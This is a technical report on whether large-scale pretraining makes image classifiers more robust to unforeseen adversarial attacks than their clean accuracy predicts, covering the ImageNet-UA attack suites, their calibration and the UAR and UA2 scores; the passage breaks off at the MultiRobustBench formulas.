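# Does larger-scale pretraining make image classifiers more robust to unforeseen attacks than their clean accuracy predicts?

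## Pretrained classifiers, unforeseen attacks and the role of clean accuracy

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns an image one label from a fixed list of classes. Its clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images it labels correctly. The usual benchmark is ImageNet-1K, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, with about 1.2 million images for training and, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), 50,000 for validation.

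A classifier with high clean accuracy can still fail badly on images altered to cause errors. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that these alterations can be too small for a person to notice. Classifiers pretrained on very large datasets are more robust than those pretrained on small ones to several kinds of alteration, including kinds they weren't trained on. They are also more accurate on unaltered images, so their greater robustness may be a separate property or may only reflect their higher clean accuracy.

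### Pretraining and its datasets

Pretraining fits a network's weights to a large dataset before a developer adapts the network to its final task. The developer either continues training all the weights on that task (fine-tuning) or freezes them and trains only a linear layer on top. "Scale" can mean the number of training images or the size of the network, and the two tend to rise together. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of 0.59 between dataset size and model size across 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images.

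Supervised pretraining uses labeled images, and the standard large dataset is ImageNet-21K, which contains ImageNet-1K. *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses* (2021) reports that it has 14,197,122 images in 21,841 classes, some with fewer than ten images. Papers that round the number of classes up call the same dataset "ImageNet-22K". *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), which introduced the ConvNeXt networks, uses a typical recipe of 90 passes over ImageNet-21K followed by 30 passes of fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K. *EfficientNetV2* (2021) reports that above 85% clean accuracy, a larger network alone brings little further improvement and more pretraining data works better. Highly accurate models without extra data are therefore harder to find, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of pretraining from that of accuracy.

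Self-supervised pretraining needs no labels. One method, used for ConvNeXt-V2, hides patches of an image and trains the network to reconstruct them. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher" network when both receive crops of the same image. It also trains the student to match the teacher's output for patches that only the teacher receives. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's earlier weights, so the teacher needs no labels either.

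DINOv2's dataset holds 142 million images. The team started from 1.2 billion web images and kept those that most resembled images in existing curated collections, including ImageNet-21K and the training part of ImageNet-1K. For its successor, *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) selected 1,689 million images from a pool of about 17 billion, and drew a tenth of their training batches from ImageNet-1K alone. Curating these large datasets therefore partly means bringing the training data closer to the test set, which is a good way to raise clean accuracy, whatever its other effects.

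In image-text pretraining, a model learns from images and their captions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known example, CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. One encoder turns images into vectors and another does the same for texts. For each batch of N pairs, training raises the similarity of the N true pairings and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. To classify an image, the user encodes a short description of every class ("a photo of a red fox") and picks the one whose vector is closest to the image's. This procedure, called zero-shot classification, needs no labeled examples from ImageNet-1K, yet with it CLIP matched the clean accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on all 1.28 million of them.

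OpenAI did not release CLIP's training data. Most replications use the open LAION collections, which hold 400 million and 5.85 billion image-text pairs according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). Web captions include wrong descriptions, spam and duplicates, so the datasets' builders filter them first. Siméoni and colleagues report that the largest recent models of this kind, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, were trained on more than 40 billion pairs.

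### How an attack works

The most common rule for what an attack may change is that the altered image must stay within a distance ε of the original, measured by an Lp norm. Under the L-infinity norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. On the usual color scale of 0 to 255, ε = 4/255 allows each value to change by at most four steps. The L2 norm limits the square root of the summed squared changes, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

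What the attacker knows also matters. A white-box attacker, unlike a black-box one, has access to the network's weights and can compute how any small change to the image would affect the output. This makes a gradient-based search possible, and the standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD).

1. Start from a random point in the allowed region around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value. The loss is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability.
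3. Move every pixel value a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If the result lies outside the allowed region, project it back to the nearest allowed point. Return to step 2.

In the notation of Mądry and colleagues, with image $x$, label $y$, weights $\theta$ and a set $S$ of allowed changes, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right),$$

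where $\Pi$ stands for the projection in step 4. Nothing in the loop requires the variables to be pixel values. They can be the brightness of simulated snowflakes or the bends in a warped image, so long as the final image depends on them smoothly enough to give a gradient.

Adversarial training puts the same search inside the training process. The developer attacks each training image with the current weights, updates the weights on the attacked version, and repeats. The goal is to solve

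$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right],$$

that is, to find the weights for which the worst allowed change does the least damage on average. It works against the attack in question, at a price in clean accuracy. One ResNet-50 loses more than 20 points: L-infinity training at ε = 8/255 takes it from 76.1% to 54.5% on clean images, and from 0.0% to 38.9% under an L-infinity attack at 4/255. These figures come from Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019, rewritten 2023), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*.

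### Attacks that no defender trained against

The defender chooses the set $S$ in those formulas, and a real attacker has no reason to stay within it. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in the first version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, define an unforeseen attack as one that is unknown to the designer of the defense and doesn't change the image's true label as humans see it. In their example, advertisers alter the pixels of an online ad to get it past ad blockers, the blockers' developers train on the altered ads, and the advertisers move on to a new alteration. Zimmerli and colleagues point to the vision systems of autonomous vehicles and to content moderation, where someone can disguise a harmful image from the filter while people still recognize it at once. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) mentions fake eyeglasses and printed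 stickers, which also fall outside any small Lp ball.

Training against one attack protects only partly against others, and beyond some point, training against a stronger version of that attack reduces this protection. Kang and colleagues trained networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet against L-infinity attacks of increasing strength. Raising the training strength from 8 to 32 color steps increased the score against L-infinity attacks from 82.6 to 88.1 but lowered the mean score against six unforeseen attacks from 42.2 to 31.8. A developer who compared only the L-infinity scores would therefore have chosen the network that was less robust to unforeseen attacks.

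The test suite from this work is ImageNet-UA. Kaufmann and colleagues rebuilt it in 2023 with eight core attacks, and they forbid defenders to train on any of them. An ordinary pretrained classifier satisfies this rule because its developers didn't train it against any attack. A web-scale training set presumably contains plenty of snow, pixelation and bad compression, all of which have a counterpart in the suite. But it will not contain versions optimized against the particular network, and the suite measures robustness to those optimized versions.

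Attacked images also have to remain recognizable to people. In the 2023 study, human raters chose the right label for 91.2% of the attacked images, compared with 95.4% of the clean ones, so nearly all of the drop in a classifier's accuracy comes from errors on images that people can still recognize.

### One gain, three readings

The 2023 results for two models show the problem. UA2 is the suite's score, the mean accuracy over the eight attacks.

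| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | UA2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K only | 76.1 | 1.6 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, with ImageNet-21K | 87.3 | 19.2 |

The gain is 11.2 points on clean images and 17.6 points under attack. Besides pretraining data, the models differ in architecture, size, the masked-image stage and data augmentation. Kaufmann and colleagues take a similar comparison as a sign that progress in computer vision has "partially tracked" unforeseen robustness. That wording fits very different explanations.

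One explanation is that the gain follows from higher clean accuracy. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared accuracy on familiar test data with accuracy on data from changed conditions, such as new satellite images or wildlife photographs, and found a strong correlation across architectures, training set sizes and training durations. If attacks behave the same way, a model's clean accuracy would predict its UA2 regardless of how it was pretrained. But those shifts were not optimized against the model, and even so the correlation was weaker for some synthetic distortions. Adversarial training does break the pattern. A ResNet-50 trained against L2 attacks has a clean accuracy of only 56.1% and a UA2 of 13.9, so any useful trend has to come from models without such training.

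If clean accuracy does predict the gain, the relation must be much steeper than proportional. Suppose that attacks spoil the same fraction of correctly classified images in both models, and that images the model gets wrong stay wrong. ResNet-50 keeps 1.6 of its 76.1 points under attack, or about 2%. At that rate ConvNeXt-V2-large would have a UA2 of about 1.8, but it has 19.2. (Both the rate and the prediction are computed here from the published table.) A steeper relation is possible, because a network that labels clean images more reliably may also place them further from the boundary between classes, which would make it harder for a bounded attack to change their labels. Estimating how steep the relation is requires fitting a trend to many models.

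Alternatively, large-scale pretraining may add robustness beyond what clean accuracy predicts. Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP models were much more robust than supervised ImageNet models of equal accuracy, though they again did not test optimized attacks. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) calls this surplus effective robustness, defined as a model's accuracy under distribution shift minus the accuracy a baseline predicts from its clean accuracy. If pretraining does add robustness in this way, pretrained models should lie above the trend of models without large-scale pretraining. They should do so even when architecture and size are held fixed, since a bigger network might account for the surplus. The clearest evidence would come from two identical networks with nearly the same clean accuracy, only one of which was trained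 on the large dataset.

Clean accuracy can predict robustness without causing it, and pretraining may well cause the gains in both. A model that falls exactly on the trend still benefits from its pretraining under attack, but no more than it would from any other method that raised clean accuracy by the same amount.

The remaining possibility is that the attacks were too weak. An attack search can miss errors, so the accuracy it measures is an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy, and the gap between them depends on the search. In one check by Kaufmann and colleagues, UA2 was 74.1 under a random grid search with 1,000 trials per image and 7.2 under a gradient-based search. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that PGD comes close to the best that any gradient-based attack can do, because repeated runs from random starting points ended at very similar losses. Their evidence came from small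 networks and small images (the MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets), so it offers little support for applying the conjecture to a billion-parameter model pretrained in a completely different way. If such a model's gradients mislead the search, a failure known as gradient masking, its score will overstate its robustness.

Adding steps and restarts, changing the loss function, or trying attacked images that fooled another network can expose a weak search. A gradient-free attack that finds more errors than PGD is a particularly bad sign. So is accuracy that barely falls as ε grows, since the larger allowed region includes everything in the smaller one. If these checks remove the pretrained model's advantage but barely change the other models' scores, the advantage came from the evaluation.

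Each of these explanations can account for part of the 17.6 points, and their shares can differ between kinds of pretraining. The checks on the attacks' search have to come first, because a poor search inflates accuracy under attack, and the resulting surplus over the trend looks exactly like effective robustness.

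## How the suites build attacks and fix their strength

Every attack in the 2023 version of ImageNet-UA is a function $A(x, \delta)$ that takes an image $x$ and a set of variables $\delta$ and returns a distorted image. For the ordinary L-infinity attack this function is just addition, $A(x, \delta) = x + \delta$, with one variable for every pixel value. In the other attacks $\delta$ holds settings of the distortion, such as the bends in a pattern of rings. Kaufmann and colleagues limit the size of $\delta$ and not the change in the pixels, so the images that attack $A$ may produce at strength $\varepsilon$ are

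$$S^{A,\varepsilon}_x = \{A(x,\delta) \mid \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\},$$

where the norm is L-infinity or L2, depending on the attack.

The search for the most damaging $\delta$ is the PGD loop from the previous section, run on $\delta$ instead of on pixel values. It looks for

$$\delta_{\text{adv}} = \underset{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon}{\mathrm{argmax}}\; L(f(A(x,\delta)), y),$$

with $f$ for the classifier and $y$ for the correct label. (The published formula has "argmin", presumably a slip, since minimizing the usual loss would help the classifier.) For this, $A$ has to be differentiable in $\delta$.

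Since $\varepsilon$ limits different variables in different attacks, its values can't be compared across attacks. For example, Snow at $\varepsilon = 15$ isn't 300 times as strong as Wood at $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Someone has to choose the strengths for each attack, and this choice has a large effect on the comparison between pretrained and other models.

### Wood and Elastic, step by step

The Wood attack overlays the image with rings that resemble the grain of a tree trunk.

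1. Take the function $F(u,v) = \sin\left(\sqrt{u^2+v^2}\right)$, where $u$ and $v$ are a pixel's coordinates measured from a center. Its value depends only on the distance from the center, so its peaks and troughs form concentric rings.
2. Let $\delta$ change the inputs to this function, which bends the rings. Draw the first $\delta$ at random within the limit.
3. Overlay the rings on the image, run the classifier and compute the loss.
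4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$. With $r = \sqrt{u^2+v^2}$, the derivative of the wave is $\partial F/\partial u = \cos(r)\,u/r$, so the gradient shows which way to shift each piece of a ring.
5. Move $\delta$ by a step of 0.005, bring any variable that has left the range from −0.05 to 0.05 back to its edge, and return to step 3. The attack takes 80 steps in all.

The search cannot remove the rings or draw anything else. It only controls where the light and dark bands fall.

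Elastic warps the image as if it were printed on rubber and stretched. It's the only core attack that Kaufmann and colleagues adapted from earlier work.

1. Give every pixel $(i,j)$ a displacement $V(i,j)$ made of two numbers, one for each direction. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 100,352 of these numbers.
2. Smooth the displacements with a Gaussian kernel, a weighted average over neighboring pixels, so that nearby pixels move together.
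3. For each pixel of the new image, look up the original at the point $(i,j) + V(i,j)$ and copy the color found there. The point usually falls between pixels, so the color is a weighted average of the four nearest ones. With a displacement of a quarter of a pixel to the right, for instance, the new pixel is 75% its old color and 25% that of its right-hand neighbor.
4. Compute the gradient, take a step, project the displacements back within the limit and repeat, for 100 steps.

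The weighted average in step 3 makes the attack differentiable. If each pixel took the color of the nearest original pixel, a tiny change in displacement would usually leave the image unchanged, so the gradient would be zero.

In the 2020 version of Elastic, Kang and colleagues instead limit each displacement to $\varepsilon$ and then smooth the displacements with a kernel of 25 × 25 pixels and a standard deviation of 3 pixels. Smoothing partly cancels neighboring displacements in opposite directions, so the actual shifts can be much smaller than $\varepsilon$.

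The other six core attacks of 2023 follow the same scheme:

- JPEG changes the numbers that the compression format uses to describe small patches of the image, then converts the result back to pixels.
- Gabor covers the image with striped noise, and the search sets the few scattered values from which the stripes are computed.
- Snow adds snowflakes, and the search sets the brightness of each one.
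- Pixel divides the image into blocks, and the search sets how strongly each block is pixelated.
- Glitch greys out the image, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the color channels separately within each bar.
- Kaleidoscope lays randomly colored polygons over the image, and the search adjusts the color inside each polygon and the brightness of the pixels on its border.

Four of the six attacks in the 2020 version (Elastic, JPEG, Snow and Gabor) have counterparts among these eight. The other two were Fog and an attack limited by the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. Fog remains in the 2023 code as one of eleven extra attacks for tuning defenses.

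Some of these distortions lower accuracy even before the search begins. At $\varepsilon = 0$, Elastic returns the original image, but Kaleidoscope still adds polygons. When the attack variables were drawn at random, with no search, Kaleidoscope reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.2% to 6.3%, while Elastic reduced it to 62.8%. The newer ConvNeXt-V2-tiny, which was 82.1% accurate on clean images, still reached 60.7% under the random polygons. Some of the gap between older and newer networks under Kaleidoscope therefore comes from how well they recognize partly covered objects.

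The random elements hardly affect the overall result, though. Kaufmann and colleagues repeated the 2023 evaluation with five random seeds, and the standard deviation of UA2 was 0.1 points for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.04 for one trained against L2 attacks.

### The 2019-2020 calibration

The first version of the suite sets attack strengths by measuring how hard each attack is for a network trained against it. An undefended network would be a poor basis for this measurement, because most attacks don't use their full strength on it. OpenAI's 2019 announcement of the suite reports that an attack with a large distortion limit uses all of it only against a strong defense. For example, the L-infinity attack at $\varepsilon = 32$ produces visibly rougher images when the target network was trained against a stronger version of the attack. This is probably because a small change is enough to make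 an undefended network confidently wrong, and the search then gains little from changing the image further. The Elastic attack is an exception and produces large distortions even on undefended networks.

The calibration uses ResNet-50 and ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth class of ImageNet-1K. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches about 87% accuracy on clean ImageNet-100 images. Kang and colleagues calibrated each attack as follows.

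1. Find a minimum strength so low that a network trained against it keeps an accuracy within 3 points of 87% while under attack.
2. Double the strength repeatedly, training a new network each time, until accuracy under attack falls below 25% or the images confuse people.
3. At every strength, record the best accuracy that any network trained against this attack achieves. (The scores of the 2019-2020 suite use this reference accuracy as a divisor.)
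4. Choose six of the strengths so that their reference accuracies are as close as possible to those of the L-infinity attack at $\varepsilon$ = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32.

In step 3, the best network has usually trained with a maximum strength higher than the test strength. Training draws the strength for each batch at random between zero and that maximum, so a typical training image is distorted less than the maximum allows.

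If $T(A,\varepsilon)$ is the reference accuracy, step 4 minimizes the sum of absolute differences,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{6}\left|\,T(A,\varepsilon_k) - T(L_\infty, 2^{k-1})\,\right|,$$

over all sets of six candidate strengths $\varepsilon_1 < \dots < \varepsilon_6$.

Gabor had ten candidates: 6.25, 12.5, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400, 800, 1600 and 3200. There are 210 ways to choose six of them, and the best match leaves out 50, 100, 200 and 3200. Kang and colleagues' code page also lists the strengths and accuracies below; the differences are calculated for this report.

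| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity strength | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Reference accuracy (%) | 84.6 | 82.1 | 76.2 | 66.9 | 40.1 | 12.9 |
| Gabor strength | 6.25 | 12.5 | 25 | 400 | 800 | 1600 |
| Reference accuracy (%) | 84.0 | 79.8 | 79.8 | 66.2 | 44.7 | 14.6 |
| Difference (points) | 0.6 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 0.7 | 4.6 | 1.7 |

Doubling the strength at each step isn't enough to produce a useful set of tests. For Gabor, the four doublings from 25 to 400 together lowered the trained networks' accuracy by only 13.6 points, while the next two lowered it by 51.6. A suite that included every strength from 25 to 400 would test nearly the same thing several times, and its average would make Gabor look like an easy attack.

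This method works best for Gabor, where the differences add up to only 13.5 points, compared with 86.8 for Fog. At the highest Fog strength, the best trained network still has an accuracy of 64.7%, compared with 12.9% for L-infinity. The Fog range evidently ended there because the fog became too thick for people before it became too hard for the network. Accuracy at the highest strength is also well above 25% for Snow (41.2%) and L1 (36.1%).

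A deeper limitation for comparing pretrained models is that the calibration makes attacks roughly equal in difficulty only for networks that trained against them. Ordinary pretrained networks have not, so the attacks can still differ widely in difficulty for them. An ordinary ResNet-50, for example, scored 24.9 against the calibrated Elastic attack and 1.8 against the calibrated JPEG attack, on a scale where 100 means as good as adversarial training.

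Calibration also takes a lot of compute. According to the 2019 text, adversarial training took at least 192 GPU-hours per network, while testing a trained network at one attack strength took about one. Training a network for each of ten candidate strengths of a single attack would therefore take at least 1,920 GPU-hours. Later users can rely on the published reference accuracies, but anyone who adds a new attack has to do this training.

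### Three fixed levels in 2023

The 2023 version has 19 attacks outside the Lp family and runs on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. Kaufmann and colleagues set low, medium and high strengths for each attack and tuned the step sizes to make the search as effective as possible. The UA2 score uses only the medium strength. The last column below comes from a study in which people labeled images attacked at that strength.

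| Attack | Norm | Low | Medium | High | Images people labeled correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | L-infinity | 1/255 | 3/255 | 6/255 | 93.4 |
| Elastic | L2 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 92.0 |
| Wood | L-infinity | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 91.4 |
| Glitch | L-infinity | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 80.2 |
| Kaleidoscope | L-infinity | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 93.0 |
| Pixel | L2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 92.6 |
| Snow | L2 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 90.0 |
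| Gabor | L-infinity | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 93.4 |

Attacks at the "medium" level vary widely in difficulty. A ResNet-50 trained against L2 attacks is 39.7% accurate under the medium JPEG attack and 0.3% accurate under the medium Kaleidoscope attack.

The range is also much narrower than before. From low to high, Gabor's strength rises by a factor of 3, compared with 256 in the earlier calibration, and Snow's by 2.5 instead of 128. (The variables behind $\varepsilon$ changed between the versions, so only these ratios are comparable, and only loosely.) In 2019, OpenAI warned that too narrow a range "can reverse qualitative conclusions" about robustness. In an example from Kang and colleagues, networks trained against L-infinity attacks appeared to be protected against L2 attacks over one restricted range of strengths but not over another. A score from a single level has no safeguard against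 this problem. But using one strength per attack requires little enough computation to compare dozens of large pretrained models, and a single strength is much easier to check with human raters.

### The human check

To check that attacked images stay recognizable, Kaufmann and colleagues hired raters through a commercial labeling platform and gave them images from 200 ImageNet classes with a list of possible labels. They told the raters that one of the labels was present. Raters could also mark an image as too corrupted, but were asked to avoid this unless necessary. Four people rated each image, and the researchers used the majority answer.

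The overall rates, as given in the previous section, were 95.4% for clean images and 91.2% for attacked ones. The eight rates in the table average 90.75% rather than 91.2%, but the difference is too small to matter.

Glitch is the outlier, with human accuracy of 80.2%. Raters marked 16.0% of its images as corrupted or ambiguous and gave a wrong label to only about 4%, so they seem to have given up on the worst images more often than they mistook one object for another. A classifier has to guess on every image. Even so, the highest accuracy under Glitch among the models in the main results is 23.8%, far below the human rate.

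The raters took four seconds per image on average and chose from a short list, while the classifiers choose among 1,000 classes. The human rates therefore test whether the object is still recognizable, but they are not a fair target for a classifier. The images may also depend on the network under attack. If that network was undefended, the distortions were probably milder than the same attacks would produce against a robust one.

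### Why strength decides the answer

Suppose for a moment that the search always finds an error when one exists. For each image, let $m(x)$ be the smallest strength at which attack $A$ can make the classifier wrong. Accuracy under attack is then the share of images that the classifier labels correctly and whose $m(x)$ is greater than $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon,f) = P\left(f(x) = y \text{ and } m(x) > \varepsilon\right).$$

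For an attack that does nothing at $\varepsilon = 0$, accuracy under attack starts at clean accuracy and can only fall as $\varepsilon$ grows. A ResNet-50 trained against L-infinity attacks shows the typical decline, from 54.5% clean accuracy to 46.8% at 2/255, 38.9% at 4/255 and 23.9% at 8/255. Two networks with the same clean accuracy can differ a great deal at intermediate values of $\varepsilon$, but the differences disappear at both ends of the curve.

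The test without a search, which used a sample of 1,000 images, shows the weak end. Swin and ViT in the table are transformer networks.

| Model | Clean (%) | JPEG (%) | Pixel (%) | Snow (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-small, trained against L-infinity attacks | 71.1 | 71.6 | 70.9 | 71.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.2 | 74.3 | 74.1 | 74.8 |
| ViT-small | 78.5 | 78.0 | 77.3 | 78.6 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-tiny | 82.1 | 82.2 | 81.5 | 81.4 |

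Every number is within 1.2 points of the clean accuracy in its row. A suite made of these three unoptimized attacks would rank models almost exactly by clean accuracy, whatever their pretraining. It would show no added robustness from pretraining beyond what clean accuracy predicts, because the attacks are too weak to reveal any.

Searching for stronger distortions can reverse which of two networks is more accurate. Without the search, an ordinary ResNet-50 averages 55.2% accuracy over the eight attacks, and one trained against L2 attacks averages 43.2%. With the search, the ordinary network drops to 1.6% and the trained one to 13.9%. The results without the search reflect each network's clean accuracy, while those with it depend much more on how much an image must change before the network misclassifies it.

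At the strong end, all ordinary networks fail together. Under the medium JPEG attack, the ordinary ResNet-50, Swin-base and two large ConvNeXt-V2 models all have an accuracy of 0.0%, although their clean accuracies run from 76.1% to 87.3%. Networks trained against Lp attacks keep between 6.9% and 52.6%, so the attack does separate some models from others. It just can't separate the ones that differ in pretraining. (DINOv2 reaches 14.3%, a result that depends on how reliable the search is for that model.)

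The calibrated strengths of the 2020 suite have the same problem. Kang and colleagues tested eight networks without adversarial training, and their JPEG scores were all 1.8 or 1.9. The eight included SqueezeNet, a very small network with 84.1% clean accuracy on the 100 classes, and a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on about a billion images, with 97.1%. Given the published reference accuracies, JPEG scores of 1.8 or 1.9 correspond to a mean accuracy of about 1.1% over the six strengths. Pretraining on the billion images could help at some lower JPEG strength without affecting these scores.

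The choice of strength levels therefore affects the size of the gain to be explained. UA2 rises by 17.6 points from the ordinary ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-V2-large, but accuracy rises by 34.7 points under Elastic, 28.1 under Wood, 3.9 under Snow and not at all under JPEG. Elastic and Wood alone account for 44% of the total gain, calculated from the published accuracies. If the suite had used a much higher strength for those two attacks, the gain would have been smaller even with the same two networks.

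It also affects the trend that a later comparison must use to judge that gain. ResNet-50 scores below 1% on six of the eight attacks, so a less accurate network could hardly do worse. As clean accuracy increases, UA2 will tend to stay flat among the weaker networks and rise only once networks are robust enough to withstand some of the attacks. A straight line fitted mostly to weak networks would therefore predict too low a UA2 for the strong ones. The pretrained models are mostly among the more accurate networks, so they would lie above that line even if pretraining had given them no more robustness than their clean accuracy predicts.

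## How accuracies under attack become a score

Ranking classifiers on a suite with several attacks and strengths requires combining each classifier's accuracies into one score. Both versions of ImageNet-UA average them, and the 2020 version also divides by the accuracy that adversarial training achieves. Neither version accounts for the tested classifier's clean accuracy. Some other scores do, and they can reverse the order of a pretrained model and an adversarially trained one.

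### UAR and mUAR

UAR stands for Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness. For an attack $A$ and a classifier $f$, Kang and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A,f) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,f)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} T(A,\varepsilon_k)},$$

where $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_6$ are the six calibrated strengths and $T$ is the reference accuracy from the calibration. The division removes differences in difficulty between attacks, at least as adversarially trained networks reveal them.

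For the Elastic attack, the six reference accuracies are 85.9, 83.2, 78.1, 75.6, 57.0 and 22.5, which add up to 402.3. An ordinary ResNet-50 has a UAR of 24.9 against this attack, so its six accuracies must add up to about 0.249 × 402.3 = 100.2, or 16.7% on average.

To see what such a score means, take an imaginary classifier that keeps the ResNet-50's clean accuracy of 94.2% at the weakest strength and gets every image wrong at the other five. Its UAR would be

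$$100 \times \frac{94.2 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0}{402.3} = 23.4.$$

A classifier that fully resisted the weakest Elastic attack and failed completely against every stronger one would also score about 24.9. The real network's accuracy presumably declines more gradually, but the sum doesn't show how it declines.

A UAR of 100 is hard to reach, but scores can exceed it. Among the networks that Kang and colleagues trained against L-infinity attacks, the best UAR against those attacks was 89.1. No single network reached 100 because the reference uses whichever network is best at each attack strength. A classifier that lost no accuracy under attack would score well above 100. Against Elastic, its UAR would be six times its clean accuracy divided by 4.023. That gives 125 for SqueezeNet (84.1% clean) and 145 for the ResNeXt-101 pretrained on about a billion images (97.1% clean). The highest UAR a model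 can reach therefore depends on its clean accuracy.

The overall score, mUAR, is the mean over the six attacks:

$$\mathrm{mUAR}(f) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{A} \mathrm{UAR}(A,f).$$

For the ordinary ResNet-50 it is 13.2. The table shows how the division affects each of the six parts. The sums and mean accuracies are computed here from the published constants and scores.

| Attack | Sum of reference accuracies | UAR of ResNet-50 | Mean accuracy of ResNet-50 (%) |
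|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic | 402.3 | 24.9 | 16.7 |
| L1 | 404.8 | 20.1 | 13.6 |
| Fog | 449.6 | 15.8 | 11.8 |
| Snow | 409.1 | 11.9 | 8.1 |
| Gabor | 369.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| JPEG | 356.2 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

The divisors are the same for every classifier, so mUAR is a weighted mean of raw accuracies. The weights don't differ much. A point of accuracy under JPEG, the attack with the smallest divisor, counts 26% more than a point under Fog. Dividing all models' accuracies under a single attack by the same positive number doesn't change their order or their correlation with clean accuracy. If raw accuracy under each attack depended only on clean accuracy, mUAR would too.

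For example, the pretrained ResNeXt-101 has an mUAR of 19.0, compared with 13.4 for the same architecture without pretraining on the billion images, a relative gain of 42%. Converting the scores back to plain mean accuracy gives about 13.1% and 9.2%, the same relative gain. Clean accuracy also rose, from 95.9% to 97.1%, and the division that produces the score does not separate the two improvements.

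### An old network and 100 classes

All the constants come from ResNet-50, a 2015 architecture, trained on ImageNet-100. Kang and colleagues recommend using them for other architectures too, so that scores remain comparable. This makes sense for a leaderboard, but "as good as adversarial training" then means as good as adversarially training one network on a fairly small dataset. Training a larger network against the same attacks might well raise the reference accuracies, though not necessarily by the same proportion for each attack.

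The reference networks also had less training data than many of the models compared with them. A ResNet-50 trained normally on ImageNet-100 has a clean accuracy of 86.7%. The ordinary ResNet-50 in the table above was trained on all of ImageNet-1K, and Kang and colleagues restricted it to the same 100 classes by ignoring its outputs for the other 900. Its clean accuracy on those classes is 94.2%. Under a very weak attack, such a model could beat the reference simply because its clean accuracy was higher.

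The constants change with the setup. For the small images of CIFAR-10, Kang and colleagues used a ResNet-56 and different attack strengths, and the reference accuracies add up to 443.5 for JPEG and 372.2 for Elastic. A point of accuracy therefore counts less under JPEG than under Elastic on CIFAR-10, but more on ImageNet-100. These weights don't measure how much each attack matters in practice.

### UA2 and the choice of attacks

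Kaufmann and colleagues dropped the division in 2023. Their score, Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy, is

$$\mathrm{UA2}(f) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{A} \mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A,f),$$

with one medium strength $\varepsilon_A$ for each of the eight core attacks. It removes nothing, neither differences in difficulty nor differences in clean accuracy. Its advantage is that it has a direct meaning: if an attacker picks one of the eight attacks at random for each image, UA2 is the percentage of images that the classifier still gets right.

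UA2 and mUAR aren't on the same scale, partly because of the division and partly because the tests differ. The 2020 tests push each image toward one randomly chosen wrong class, while any wrong label counts as a success in the 2023 attacks. The number of classes also differs.

Equal weights make the score sensitive to which attacks are in the suite. DINOv2 ViT-large has the highest UA2 in the main results, 27.7, followed by a ViT-base trained against L-infinity attacks, with 25.8. (A smaller table in the same paper gives 27.2 for DINOv2, but its eight accuracies average 27.7.) Under the Kaleidoscope attack, their accuracies are 46.2% and 8.1%. Without it, the mean over the other seven attacks would be 25.1 for DINOv2 and 28.3 for the ViT-base, so the pretrained model's lead over the adversarially trained one depends on that attack. Counting JPEG one and a half times would also put the ViT-base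 first. These comparisons don't yet account for clean accuracy.

An attacker who knows the model would pick the attack that lowers its accuracy most, not a random one. ConvNeXt-V2-large's accuracy would be zero if the attacker always chose JPEG. The ViT-base's accuracy would be at most 8.1%, its result under Kaleidoscope.

### Other suites with several attacks

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, score both the average and the worst case. They tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, which makes 180 attacks. Their competitiveness ratio compares a model's accuracy under each attack, $\mathrm{acc}(f,P)$, with the best accuracy any model could reach, $\mathrm{acc}^*(P)$, which they estimate through adversarial training:

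$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{avg}} = 100 \times \mathbb{E}_P\left[\frac{\mathrm{acc}(f,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}\right], \qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}} = 100 \times \min_P \frac{\mathrm{acc}(f,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}.$$

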